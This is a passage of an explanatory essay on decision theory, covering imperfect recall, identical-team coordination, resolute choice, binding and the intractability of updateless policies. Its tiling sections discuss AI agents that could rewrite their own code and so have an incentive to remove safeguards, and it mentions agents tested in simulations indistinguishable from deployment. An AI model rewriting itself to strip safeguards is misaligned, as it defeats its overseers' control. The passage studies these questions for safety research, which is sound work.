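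Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues for redescribing the problem so that nobody faces the same decision twice on one trip. His version has two agents, and chance decides which of them acts at the first intersection. If both follow the same rule, the only equilibrium is to continue with probability 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein point out another equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its average payoff is 2, because half the time the agent who continues comes first and they get home. The driver cannot achieve this because nothing distinguishes her first self from her second. A label that distinguished them would raise her payoff from 4/3 to 2, even if it didn't tell her where she was.

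### Teams of identical players

In game theory, a player who forgets something it once knew has *imperfect recall*. In *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) see no sharp line between a player who forgets having faced a decision before, several copies of one agent, and separate players who all follow the same rule. We can therefore learn something about copies from results about identical teammates.

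Emmons and colleagues proved such a result for teams whose members all receive the same payoff. A shared rule is *locally optimal* if the members cannot raise the payoff by all making the same small change to it. They showed that every locally optimal shared rule is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no member could do better by departing from it alone, even by a large change.

They suppose that one member could raise the payoff by switching to some action, and then have every member move a tiny probability *ε* to that action instead. The chance that this changes exactly one member's action is roughly proportional to *ε*, while the chance that it changes two or more is at most proportional to *ε*². When *ε* is small enough, almost all the effect comes from single changes, which help on average. A small change would therefore improve the shared rule, so the rule was not locally optimal.

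Their main example has the same structure as Dai's problem without the numbers. Two self-driving taxis each choose between passengers who want to go home and passengers who want to go to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis make different trips and 1 if they make the same trip. The best shared rule is to toss a coin, which gives an expected payoff of 1.5. If one taxi tosses a coin, the expected payoff is 1.5 whatever the other does, so neither taxi can raise it alone.

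But the coin toss is unstable, because if one taxi becomes even slightly more likely to choose the home trip, the other does better by always driving to work. Emmons and colleagues found that, except in some special cases where randomizing makes no difference, a locally optimal shared rule is stable against small, uncoordinated changes only if it involves no randomizing. They then generated games with two to five players and random payoffs. In 36 to 60 per cent of the games, depending on their size, the best shared rule they could find involved randomizing.

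A Nash equilibrium may also be much worse than the best plan. The 2023 paper by Tewolde and colleagues includes a game in which a forgetful player chooses L, C or R, possibly twice, and finally X or Y. L, then R, then X pays 5. R followed by Y pays 1, and everything else pays nothing. The best plan is to toss a coin between L and R each time and then choose X, which is worth 1.25 on average. But a player who plans to choose C and then X gets nothing and sees no reason to change, because changing a single choice never earns anything. If it treats each choice as separate, this player is trapped by a decision it cannot tell apart from an earlier one, whereas the agent with the red and green buttons was trapped even though it could tell its two presses apart.

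A player that reasons evidentially escapes this trap because it considers changing both choices together. It can still get stuck on R followed by Y, which is worth 1, because moving to the best plan requires changing its rule for two different decisions at once. The best plan always passes both the causal and the evidential test, but worse plans can pass them too.

An agent has to compare whole plans to be sure of finding the best one, which can be very hard. The value of a plan is a polynomial in the probabilities it assigns to actions, like the driver's 4*p* − 3*p*², and the polynomial's degree can rise each time the agent has to choose again. Maximizing such polynomials is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast general method would also solve many other problems for which nobody has a fast method. According to Tewolde and colleagues, this is true even of games three moves deep in which all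 the player's decisions look the same. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025), in *Simplifying imperfect recall games*, note that the problem remains NP-hard when players never forget whether they have faced a decision before. They also identify a new class of games that can be solved quickly by changing the order of the actions.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on 61 problems, including some in which AI agents are tested in simulations that they cannot tell from real use. A commercial program that guarantees the best plan finished only on tiny problems, so the researchers looked for plans that pass the causal test instead. *Regret matching*, which shifts probability towards actions that would have done better so far, usually found these plans much faster than standard methods, and the plans were at least as good. An agent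 that relies on such methods may still get stuck in a trap like the one above.

### Players who share a goal but not an algorithm

Copies can rely on each other to do the same calculation, unlike two strangers who want the same thing. Other theories try to explain how such strangers coordinate.

The 2025 paper by Tewolde and colleagues gives a useful test case in which two players each pick a colour without communicating. If both pick red, each gets 10 points. If they match on yellow, blue or green, each gets 12. If their colours differ, they get nothing. When nothing distinguishes the three better colours, the players can only pick among them at random. They would then match one time in three, for an average of 4 points each, so they do better to both pick red and get 10.

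Copies with a shared tie-breaking rule do not have this difficulty. If they go through the colours alphabetically, both pick blue and get 12. The copies lost $5 in Dai's problem without numbers because they could not tell themselves apart, but that inability does no harm here because they need to match.

The economist Thomas Schelling proposed in 1960 that people often coordinate on a *focal point*, an option that stands out to each of them and that each expects to stand out to the other. In his best-known example, two people must meet in New York without having agreed on a place, and many of those asked chose Grand Central Station. Similarly, players who had just been talking about a green car might both pick green and get their 12 points. The theory explains how strangers can coordinate using details that a table of payoffs leaves out. But it applies only when something stands out to both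 players, and the option that stands out may not be a good one.

*Team reasoning*, which the economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed, addresses a different puzzle, in which two people, rather than one agent at two times, face the red and green buttons. It seems obvious that both should press green, but ordinary game theory does not rule out both pressing red, because that is an equilibrium. A team reasoner first asks "What should we do?" and then "What should I do?" The best combination is for both to press green, so each presses green as their part in it.

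Team reasoning is close to UDT 1.1, except that a team reasoner has to judge whether the other person is also reasoning as a team member. Sugden holds that people have reason to do their part only if they are confident enough that the others will do theirs. In Bacharach's version, some members may not reason as a team, and the rest choose the plan that is best given that risk.

Team reasoning explains why people choose green over red, which prominence alone does not. But team reasoning doesn't determine whether the players in the colour game should pick yellow, blue or green, because all three are equally good for the team. To choose among them, the players need a focal point or, if they are copies, a common tie-breaking rule.

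A small difference in payoffs may not be enough for strangers to coordinate on the best colour. Suppose the three better colours pay 11.9, 12 and 12.1. Copies that calculate from the same prior will both pick the colour worth 12.1. Tewolde and colleagues cite an argument by the game theorist Eric van Damme that if the players are slightly uncertain about the payoffs, both may have reason to pick red instead.

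Strangers who play repeatedly can create their own focal point. In the first round, each picks yellow, blue or green at random. After a match, both repeat their colour. After a mismatch, each tosses a coin to decide whether to keep their colour or switch to the other's, which gives them an even chance of matching in the next round. If both follow this rule, their average approaches 12 points a round. The absent-minded driver could not use this rule, because it requires remembering the previous round.

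## Reasons for keeping to an earlier plan, and what has been proved

The absent-minded driver sees nothing on the highway that she didn't expect at the bar, so it is easy to say that she should keep to her plan. It is harder to say that an agent should pay in counterfactual mugging. Its earlier self would have wanted it to pay on tails, but it is not obvious why that should matter to the later self, who knows how the coin landed and has to hand over the $10.

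### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Agents differ in how they take their own later choices into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry explains the differences with the story of Ulysses, who wants to hear the Sirens sing and then sail home to Ithaca. He knows that once he hears them, he will want to stay on their island forever.

A *naive* chooser picks the plan that looks best now and assumes it will follow through. A naive Ulysses sails past the Sirens' island untied and never gets home. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what it will want to do later, rules out any plan it would abandon, and picks the best of the rest. A sophisticated Ulysses orders his crew to tie him to the mast and gets home, though somewhat humiliated. A *resolute* chooser carries out the plan that was best at the start, even if it would now rather do something else.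 Ulysses can't count on being resolute, because the Sirens' song changes what he wants. Defenders of resolute choice have in mind agents whose goals stay the same.

The agent in counterfactual mugging is of this kind. Suppose it hears Omega's terms before the coin toss and can buy a $5 contract that forces it to pay on tails.

| Chooser | Before the toss | Result on tails | Result on heads | Average |
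|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Plans to pay, buys no contract | $0 (it refuses) | $0 | $0 |
| Sophisticated | Buys the contract | −$15 | $95 | $40 |
| Resolute | Plans to pay, buys no contract | −$10 | $100 | $45 |

The naive agent expects to average $45 but gets nothing, because Omega foresees that it will change its mind. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would change its own mind, so it spends $5 on a contract that prevents this. The resolute agent doesn't need the contract. If nobody offers a contract, the sophisticated agent also gets nothing.

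A resolute agent sticks to a plan it has made, whereas an updateless agent follows the plan it would have made beforehand. The updateless agent therefore pays even if it first hears of Omega after the toss.

The best-known defender of resolute choice is the philosopher Edward McClennen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that an agent that acts against its present preferences to fulfil an old plan seems to commit the sunk-cost fallacy, like someone who sits through a bad film because they have paid for the ticket. If the agent cares about keeping its commitments, the entry argues, its present preferences should already reflect that. The entry also suggests that defenders of resolute choice may be describing agents who are not free to choose again, which would be a different problem.

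The economist Peter Hammond showed that agents who maximize expected utility can always carry out the plan that looked best at the start, provided their goals are stable and they update in the standard way. Agents with other kinds of preferences sometimes cannot. This result applies to ordinary decision trees, in which the payoff at the end of one path does not depend on what the agent would have done on another. Omega's payment on heads does depend on what the agent would do on tails, so an agent can maximize expected utility at every step and still abandon its plan unless it is resolute.

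Many decision theorists regard sophisticated choice as the rational kind, but it seems to be rare. In the experiment reported in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, very few subjects were sophisticated. Most were naive or resolute, and the naive group was slightly larger.

### Plans, intentions and regret

Intuitions about resoluteness vary with the example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) entry discusses Gregory Kavka's *toxin puzzle*, in which a billionaire offers someone $1 million if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, and they keep it whether or not they drink.

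Most people would accept a day of illness for $1 million. But the money is for intending to drink the toxin, so by the afternoon drinking it will gain them nothing, and someone who foresees that they won't drink can hardly intend to. A resolute person can form the intention and collect the money. McClennen and David Gauthier conclude that drinking is rational, arguing that a rational agent follows the way of deliberating that serves it best overall, even when that leads to an action that does not serve it. Others find it absurd to drink a toxin for no gain.

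The philosopher Michael Bratman gives plans a more limited authority. He holds that planners are under rational pressure to keep to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it, and that they should consider how they will see things at the end. If they would regret abandoning the plan, that counts against doing so. This test seems to give little reason to drink the toxin, since someone who has the million and isn't ill has nothing to regret.

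The test matters more in Warren Quinn's puzzle of the *self-torturer*. A man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, each passing slightly more current through his body than the last. Every week he can move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently move back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to move up, and he ends in agony that no amount of money could make worthwhile. If he decides in advance where to stop, and stops there, he can be rich and still comfortable.

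This story has no predictor, and the man's preferences do not change, so it shows that plans can be useful to an agent that acts entirely alone. But Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman point out that he only has to stop somewhere soon enough. He could do this without a plan, by sometimes declining the next step even though it looks better. So the puzzle gives him a reason to limit himself, but not to stop exactly where his earlier self decided. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the agent has only two options, to pay or not to pay.

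### The argument from dynamic consistency

A more general argument for acting on earlier plans starts from what an agent would do to itself if it could:

1. Before making an observation, the agent prefers one policy to all the others.
2. It can bind its later self to that policy, or rewrite its own code so that the later self will follow it.
3. If it expects its later self to do something else, it has a reason to bind or rewrite it.
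4. So an agent that never has a reason to change itself must already act as if it were bound.

In counterfactual mugging, an agent that hears the terms early enough prefers the policy of paying, so step 1 holds. That policy may be a poor one if the agent's prior is bad, but the argument does not depend on the policy being good. The other steps are more open to dispute.

### When an agent cannot bind itself

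Meacham explains that people use "binding" in two senses. It can mean having extra options, each of which leads straight to the outcome that some plan would have produced, or having the willpower to carry out whatever one plans. Extra options can help an agent that always follows standard decision theory a great deal. Willpower makes no difference to it, because an agent that carried out a plan conflicting with the theory would not always be following the theory.

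Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne illustrate this with *Satan's Apple*. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces: a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. The value of each piece to her equals its size. If she takes infinitely many, she will be thrown out of Eden, a loss of 10 on the same scale.

Taking any given piece makes Eve slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, because one more piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. She therefore takes every piece and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would have almost the whole apple and stay in Eden.

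Arntzenius and colleagues excuse the theory she follows because she cannot bind herself. Meacham replies that this amounts to saying she would have been all right in a different situation. He compares her to a man who must travel to Damascus or Aleppo while Death waits in whichever city it predicted he would choose. If the man could toss a coin that Death couldn't foresee, he would have an even chance of surviving. But he has no such coin, and a theory that gives him bad advice is not excused by the fact that it would give good advice to someone who had one or who was omniscient.

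Meacham accepts a narrower excuse, that a loss does not count against a particular decision rule if no rule could avoid it without binding. But some rules would keep Eve in Eden without binding, such as one that requires agents to do what they would have wanted to bind themselves to do.

If we excuse every loss that binding would prevent, we also get odd results in other disputes. In *Newcomb's problem*, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. Evidential decision theorists take only the closed box and usually get $1 million. Causal decision theorists take both, because their choice can't affect what is already in the closed box, and they usually get $1,000.

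Defenders of causal decision theory reply that evidential decision theorists also do badly if both boxes are transparent. They take both boxes once they see the contents, and the predictor foresees this. But an evidential decision theorist would bind herself to take one box if she could do so before looking, so her loss can be excused by her inability to bind herself. A causal decision theorist does not have this excuse if the predictor acted before she was born, because binding herself could not cause a different prediction. The principle behind the excuse, which Arntzenius and colleagues introduced to defend standard decision theory, therefore favours evidential over causal decision theory.

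An agent may want to bind itself even when nobody rewards or punishes it for the kind of agent it is. Meacham retells Arntzenius's case, in which the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win.

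An evidential agent always bets on the Red Sox, whether the predictor says "you will win" or "you will lose", since winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. It can expect to lose $7 over the series, whereas betting on the Yankees every time would earn about $7. Before the predictor speaks, the agent would want to commit to ignoring the prediction.

### When binding makes an agent worse off

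Step 3 assumes that an agent does better if it can settle its later choices now. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz describes a case in which an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) does worse with that ability. The case is a version of Newcomb's problem. The open box is empty, and the closed box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. The agent can also toss a coin to decide how many boxes to take. The predictor foresees the agent's choices but not how the coin will land.

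Before learning what is in the closed box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The table gives the total for each plan, averaged over the toss if there is one.

| Plan | Closed box has $100 | Closed box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
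| Take both, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |
| Toss the coin, bet "right" | $75 | −$25 |
| Toss the coin, bet "wrong" | $125 | $25 |

Suppose the agent can fix both choices at once and considers taking one box and betting "right". It would then be confident that the closed box contained $100, so taking both boxes and betting "wrong" would look better, at $175 against $125. Every other plan is unstable in the same way, except tossing the coin and betting "wrong". Under that plan, the closed box is as likely to be empty as full, so the agent expects $75.

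Now suppose it makes the choices one at a time. It trusts the predictor, so it knows it will bet "right" when the time comes. Given that, taking one box is a stable choice, which earns $125. (Taking both boxes is stable too, but Schwarz favours a version of causal decision theory that picks the best stable option.) Such an agent should therefore not bind itself, even if it can do so for free.

Fixing both choices lets the agent make the most of whatever is in the box, but it also makes the box less likely to contain anything. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that the best plan can differ from the best act in this way because an agent controls only what it does at the moment, so it should treat its future actions like those of another agent. Two prisoners who betray each other would both have done better if both had stayed silent, but neither could bring that about alone.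 Schwarz thinks the same is true of an agent at two different times.

This case is a problem for step 3 only if the agent evaluates plans causally. If the agent instead values each plan by the payoff it should expect on learning that it follows that plan, then taking one box and betting "right" is worth $125, and every other plan is worth $75 or less. This agent would choose the same plan whether it fixed both choices at once or made them separately, so binding itself would neither help nor harm it.

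### From wanting to bind to acting as if bound

Even if an agent had good reason to bind itself to a plan, it doesn't obviously follow that it should act as if it had done so. Someone who should have insured their house last year, but didn't, has no reason to send the insurer a premium after a year without a fire. Similarly, an updateful agent can agree that a contract would have been worth having before the toss, but it has no contract, the coin came up tails, and paying now won't create one.

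The comparison would be closer if the insurer had been ready to compensate anyone it expected to pay the premium at the end of a year without a fire. An owner disposed to pay would then have been covered all year. Paying in December would still cause nothing, but only owners who do pay would have had that cover. The two sides disagree about whether this fact about the kind of agent one is can be a reason to act.

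Schwarz's point about control suggests that it can't. The forum post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* avoids the dispute by treating loyalty to earlier plans as something like cooperating with one's past self, a consideration outside decision theory. It reaches the same recommendations, but someone who sees no reason to cooperate with their past self would be no more willing to pay.

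Meacham proposes *cohesive decision theory*, which tells an agent to take the action that belongs to the plan with the highest expected utility under the agent's initial probabilities. The rule is close to UDT 1.1, and it doesn't require the agent to have made a plan or have any willpower. Several people objected to Meacham that an agent should do what is reasonable by its current beliefs. He answers that this begs the question if "reasonable" just means whatever standard decision theory recommends. He would instead judge a rule by whether it gives sensible advice across many cases.

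That test does not always favour cohesive decision theory. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but believes she will start drinking if she goes. The best plan is to go and not drink, so under cohesive decision theory she should go. Under standard decision theory she should stay at home, because she is likely to relapse. Acting as if bound by a plan is dangerous for an agent whose later self may not follow it.

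In *Coherent Care*, Demski argues against the view that standard and updateless theories don't conflict because standard theories are about the best action and updateless theories are about the best policy. A decision theory can be advice for someone who already has certain beliefs and options, or a design for an agent that will face a whole problem. Demski thinks only the design view captures what it means to put an agent into a decision problem. If we judge designs by their average results, an agent that pays in counterfactual mugging is better than one that refuses.

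Demski also argues that something is a single agent because its parts serve a common purpose, as a shark's skin helps it glide through the water and its heart pumps blood for the rest of its body. Good advice should not set an agent's decisions against each other. An earlier self that pays for a contract to restrain its later self uses up resources in that kind of conflict. But Demski concedes that updateless agents, unlike causal and evidential agents, need a prior from before their observations to work out which policy is best.

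The argument from dynamic consistency is strongest for agents that can rewrite themselves. An updateful agent that can do this would rewrite itself as soon as it saw a benefit, and from then on it would act as if bound. But what it becomes depends on when it rewrites itself. A causal agent that waits until after Omega's scan, for example, will not make itself pay. So the argument supports keeping to plans that an earlier self would have had reason to enforce when it had the chance. If no earlier self had that chance, keeping to the plan has to be justified by arguments like Meacham's or Demski's.

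### Decision theories that recommend themselves

In 1982, the philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out that choosing a decision theory is itself a decision, so we can ask whether a theory would recommend itself. Meacham sets aside cases where any theory would fail to do so, such as when an agent expects to forget things, acquire different goals or break its own rule. Even then, evidential decision theory fails to recommend itself with the transparent boxes, because an evidential agent expects to do better by following a rule of always taking one box. Causal decision theory fails with Satan's Apple. In a forum comment, Sylvester Kollin suggests that sophisticated choice may undermine itself too, although this might depend on how one interprets it.

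Demski and colleagues study a closely related property, which they call *tiling*. A set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties has no incentive to change them, so that they repeat over time like a pattern of tiles across a floor. They are mainly interested in AI systems that could alter their own code, because a safeguard is of little use if the system has an incentive to remove it.

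Earlier research on tiling mostly concerned agents that act only on what they can prove. Such an agent wants to prove that whatever its successor proves is true. But Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent proof system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove this about itself. The resulting lack of trust is usually called the *Löbian obstacle*, as in LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* wiki entry. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not apply to reasoning with probabilities, and Demski and colleagues use this to prove their results, which they present as mathematical sketches.

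### A proof for UDT 1.1

In their model, some actions are self-modifying, meaning they force the agent to respond in certain ways to certain other observations. Each of these actions has an imitation that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. For example, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also pretend to.

Any policy that includes self-modification therefore has a counterpart without it, in which the agent only acts as if it were modifying itself and later chooses the actions that the modification would have forced. Demski and colleagues call this counterpart the *effective policy*.

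They then assume that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective behaviour. In a fair world, an agent may lose utility for walking east, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because without one, any agent that leaves itself unchanged could lose utility for doing so.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let *π* be any policy that includes self-modification, and let *π*′ be its effective policy. They have the same effective behaviour, so by fairness

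E[*U* | *π*] = E[*U* | *π*′].

Every policy that includes self-modification thus has an equally good alternative that does not. UDT 1.1 chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, so it never strictly prefers to modify itself. It might still do so if its tie-breaking rule favoured a policy that includes self-modification.

In counterfactual mugging, an agent could rewrite itself before the coin toss so that it had to pay on tails, or it could leave its code alone and pay on tails anyway. Both policies are worth $45, and an agent using UDT 1.1 can follow either, so it gains nothing by rewriting itself.

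The proof holds even if the prior is bad. An agent with absurd initial beliefs would also choose to leave itself alone, because it judges possible changes by those same beliefs. The fairness assumption also leaves out any benefit that does not show in behaviour, such as saved computing time.

Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying for another reason. One calculation settles the whole policy, so the agent never has to trust a separate decision by its later self. If the agent repeated the calculation later, it would get the same answer. But real agents cannot plan for every observation in advance and have to do new thinking when a situation arises.

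Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff proposed that a good tiling result should satisfy their *Vingean Principle*, which says that an agent must be able to trust its successor without predicting exactly what the successor will do. Suppose a prize is behind the left-hand door if a long calculation gives an even number, and behind the right-hand door if it gives an odd one. An earlier self that hasn't done the calculation can't say which door its later self will open. But if it knows that the later self will finish the calculation correctly, it can be sure that the later self will choose the door with the prize. Forcing the later self to open a particular door would halve the chance of winning.

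Researchers have built mathematical models in which agents can reason about themselves without contradiction, but some of these models assume that a computation can look ahead to the output of any computation, including its own. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski objects that such models don't explain how to trust an agent whose actions one can't predict in detail.

### Two proofs for UDT 1.0

UDT 1.0 is closer to what the Vingean Principle requires, because it considers one action at a time and is uncertain about the rest of its policy. But it can fail to coordinate with itself, and it might then want to turn itself into UDT 1.1. Demski and colleagues first rule this out by assuming *Policy Coordination*, which means that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, the agent also judges each action in that policy to be at least as good as the action it actually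 takes. An agent facing the red and green buttons can violate this assumption, because it may think that pressing green once is worse than pressing red once, even though pressing green twice is better than pressing red twice.

Suppose an agent using UDT 1.0 strictly prefers a self-modifying action on some observation. Its actual policy then includes that action. By fairness, the effective policy is as good overall as the actual one. By Policy Coordination, the agent must then judge the corresponding action in the effective policy to be at least as good as the self-modifying one. But the corresponding action doesn't modify the agent, which contradicts the supposition. So an agent using UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself.

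Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this result either. The agent trusts its later choices only because they have assumed that it thinks well of them, an assumption they themselves call unjustifiable. Their stronger theorem has the agent reason about how it makes decisions. It needs five assumptions:

- *Limited Self-Modification*: a self-modifying action changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and it can't force further self-modification.
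- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: a self-modifying action is worth exactly as much as its imitation would be if the later self were going to take the forced action anyway.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: the agent expects at least as much from "whichever later action belongs to the best pair of actions" as it would if it knew which action that was.
- *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that the later action that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair.
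- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that it chooses by UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions this will lead to.

An *argmax* is the option that gives the highest value, as opposed to the value itself. A "pair" here consists of an action now that modifies nothing and an action on the later observation. The proof compares the value of modifying now with the value of leaving the later self free:

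1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, modifying now is worth the same as imitating the modification now and taking the forced action later.
2. That is one possible pair of actions, so it is worth no more than the best pair.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best action now combined with "whichever later action belongs to the best pair".
4. By Action Coordination, the agent can replace this description with "whichever later action looks best by itself".
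5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent already knows that its later self will choose in that way. So the value in step 4 is just the value of the best action now, with the later self left free.

Modifying now is therefore never better than the best action that modifies nothing. The agent can conclude this without knowing what its later self will do. But the theorem does not cover the red and green buttons. If the agent expects its other instance to press red, then red looks like the best button for it to press, even though the best pair of actions is for both to press green. Such an agent violates Action Coordination, which the theorem assumes.

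### How much the agent has to know

Faith in Joint Argmax is demanding because an agent may be unsure what its own later calculation will return. Suppose the best pair of actions includes a later action X and has a value of 10, while replacing X with Y would lower the value to 8. The agent thinks its later calculation has a 70 per cent chance of returning X and a 30 per cent chance of returning Y. If the agent would learn nothing more from the result about how good X and Y are, leaving its later self free has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. Forcing X has a value of 10, so the agent would rather rewrite itself.

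The assumption excludes this by requiring the agent to value the unknown choice at 10 or more. Demski and colleagues compare this requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They think it almost violates the Vingean Principle, because the agent's estimates have to be as good as if it could predict its later choice.

They list other weaknesses too. The agent has to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, which can lead to contradictions without special care. They think it should be possible to relax the limit on self-modification considerably, though not completely. An agent that learns from experience can't learn whether a permanent change was good, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

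A sequel, *Communication & Trust* (2025), no longer separates self-modifying actions from other actions. The earlier model assumed that self-modifying actions have known effects and always work. In the sequel, the agent assigns every action some probability of disrupting the agent's computation. This is more realistic, since a robot may botch a repair or damage itself while doing something else. Demski considers it an incremental improvement.

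A preliminary working note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to relax the most demanding assumption, Faith in Joint Argmax, by letting the agent undervalue its later choice by up to *ε*. The proof uses this assumption only once, so modifying is better than the best alternative by at most *ε*. In the example with X and Y, *ε* would be 0.6.

The note then considers an agent that faces its decisions repeatedly and tests hypotheses about how much each choice will earn. Under further conditions, the apparent advantage of modifying itself, averaged over all the rounds so far, shrinks towards zero. This result no longer requires the agent to know from the start how good its later choices will be.

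One of these conditions is that the agent's expectations about its later action do not depend on what it does now. In the note's example of what can go wrong otherwise, one action earns 0.9 or 0.2, depending on what the agent does on the other observation, and an alternative earns 0.8 or 0.1. The first is better by 0.1 either way. But if the agent expects to respond badly after the first action and well after the alternative, it values them at 0.2 and 0.8 and picks the alternative. Independence prevents this, but it is a strong condition for an agent whose choices all come from the same code. The note's suggested remedies are to use a weaker condition, which would give up the guarantee that the agent finds the best overall policy, or to require the agent to explore its options.

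An average over many rounds also offers limited protection against a change the agent can make only once. The agent's preference for modifying itself could become rare enough for the average to approach zero and still be strong in some round. If the agent made a permanent change in that round, it might have no later chance to learn that it should have trusted itself.

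## Why an agent's earliest self plans badly

The proof that an agent using UDT 1.1 never prefers to modify itself assumes that the agent can find the best policy before it has observed anything. Except in very small problems, this takes more calculation than any agent could do, and it requires knowledge that a real agent could only get later.

### Counting the policies

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions ten times, and after each choice it makes one of two possible observations. The first step has one decision point, and the second has two, because the agent may have made either observation. The number doubles at each step and reaches 512 at the tenth, for a total of 1,023 decision points. A policy assigns one of the two actions to each decision point, so there are 2¹⁰²³ policies.

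Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the general formulas. With *m* possible observations, *k* possible actions and *n* steps:

- Decision points: *D* = (*m*ⁿ − 1) / (*m* − 1)
- Policies: *k*ᴰ

The number of policies is *double exponential* in the number of steps, because *n* appears in the exponent of an exponent. With two observations and two actions, it grows like this:

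| Steps | Decision points | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 5 | 31 | about 2 billion |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ |

Diffractor, the pseudonymous writer of the forum sequence *UDT1.01*, calls updateless decision theory (UDT) 1.1 "ludicrously hard to compute" and considers double-exponential algorithms terrible for anyone hoping to build a working agent. The number of policies grows even faster if a policy can also depend on the agent's own past actions. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) includes a small patrolling problem in which an agent planning four steps ahead has 5²⁷⁹³¹ policies. A computer that had checked a billion billion policies every second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10³⁵ by now.

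A problem with many policies can still be easy to solve. In an ordinary decision tree, the agent can work backwards. It picks the better action at each of the 512 final decision points, uses those results to pick at each of the 256 before them, and so on, which takes only 1,023 comparisons. This works only if, as in the umbrella example, what happens after one series of observations does not depend on what the agent would have done after another.

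Copies that observe different things break this condition, because the best action for one copy depends on what the others would do after observations it has not made. According to Amato, finding the best plan for a team of this kind takes essentially double-exponential time in the worst case, compared with exponential time for a single agent with incomplete information. A predictor creates the same difficulty for an agent on its own. Finding a nearly optimal plan is not always easier. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof that, for agents with imperfect recall, it is NP-hard even to tell whether some plan reaches a target value or every plan misses it by a fixed margin.

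Working backwards also becomes infeasible in longer problems, because it visits every decision point, and over 100 steps there are about 10³⁰. The statistician Leonard Savage, who set out the standard theory of expected utility with subjective probabilities in 1954, was aware of this. He contrasted two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." His theory formalizes the first, but in a passage that his son quotes in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), he wrote that it was beyond our power to plan even a picnic or a game of chess in this way. Binmore (2017) explains in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage meant his theory only for a *small world*, in which the agent can examine in advance every decision it might face. Savage called it "preposterous" to use the theory anywhere else.

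### An environment that rewards one policy

*UDT1.01* argues that no method can, in general, find the best policy without checking every policy. In its model, an *environment* is a rule that takes the agent's whole policy and its observations so far, and gives the probability of each possible next observation. A predictor in the environment can therefore respond to anything the agent would do in any situation.

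For any policy, there is an environment in which an agent with exactly that policy does very well, and an agent that would act differently at even one decision point does terribly. For the ten-step agent, this is like a combination lock with 1,023 two-way switches. Setting most of the switches correctly doesn't improve the result, so a failure rules out only the policy that was tried. Living through the ten steps doesn't help much, because the agent visits only ten of its decision points and cannot tell which of its 1,023 responses was wrong.

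An agent could find the winning policy in a description of its environment only if whoever wrote the description had already solved the problem. A method that has to work in every environment can't rely on that, so any practical version of updateless decision theory (UDT) has to assume that some environments will not occur.

Such an environment can also do damage merely by being possible. Suppose an agent's prior gives a 2 per cent chance to an environment that gives a reward of 1,000 for following one prescribed policy and nothing otherwise. The other 98 per cent goes to an ordinary environment, where the agent can get a reward of up to 10 by responding sensibly to what it sees. Following the policy has an expected reward of at least 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, and not following it has at most 0.98 × 10 = 9.8, so an updateless agent follows it.

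The updateless agent continues to obey even after seeing conclusive evidence that it is in the ordinary environment, for the same reason that it pays Omega after tails. Its policy already takes account of every observation it could make. An updateful agent would drop the prescribed policy as soon as it saw the evidence. If the 2 per cent was a mistake, the updateless agent will keep acting on it whatever it observes.

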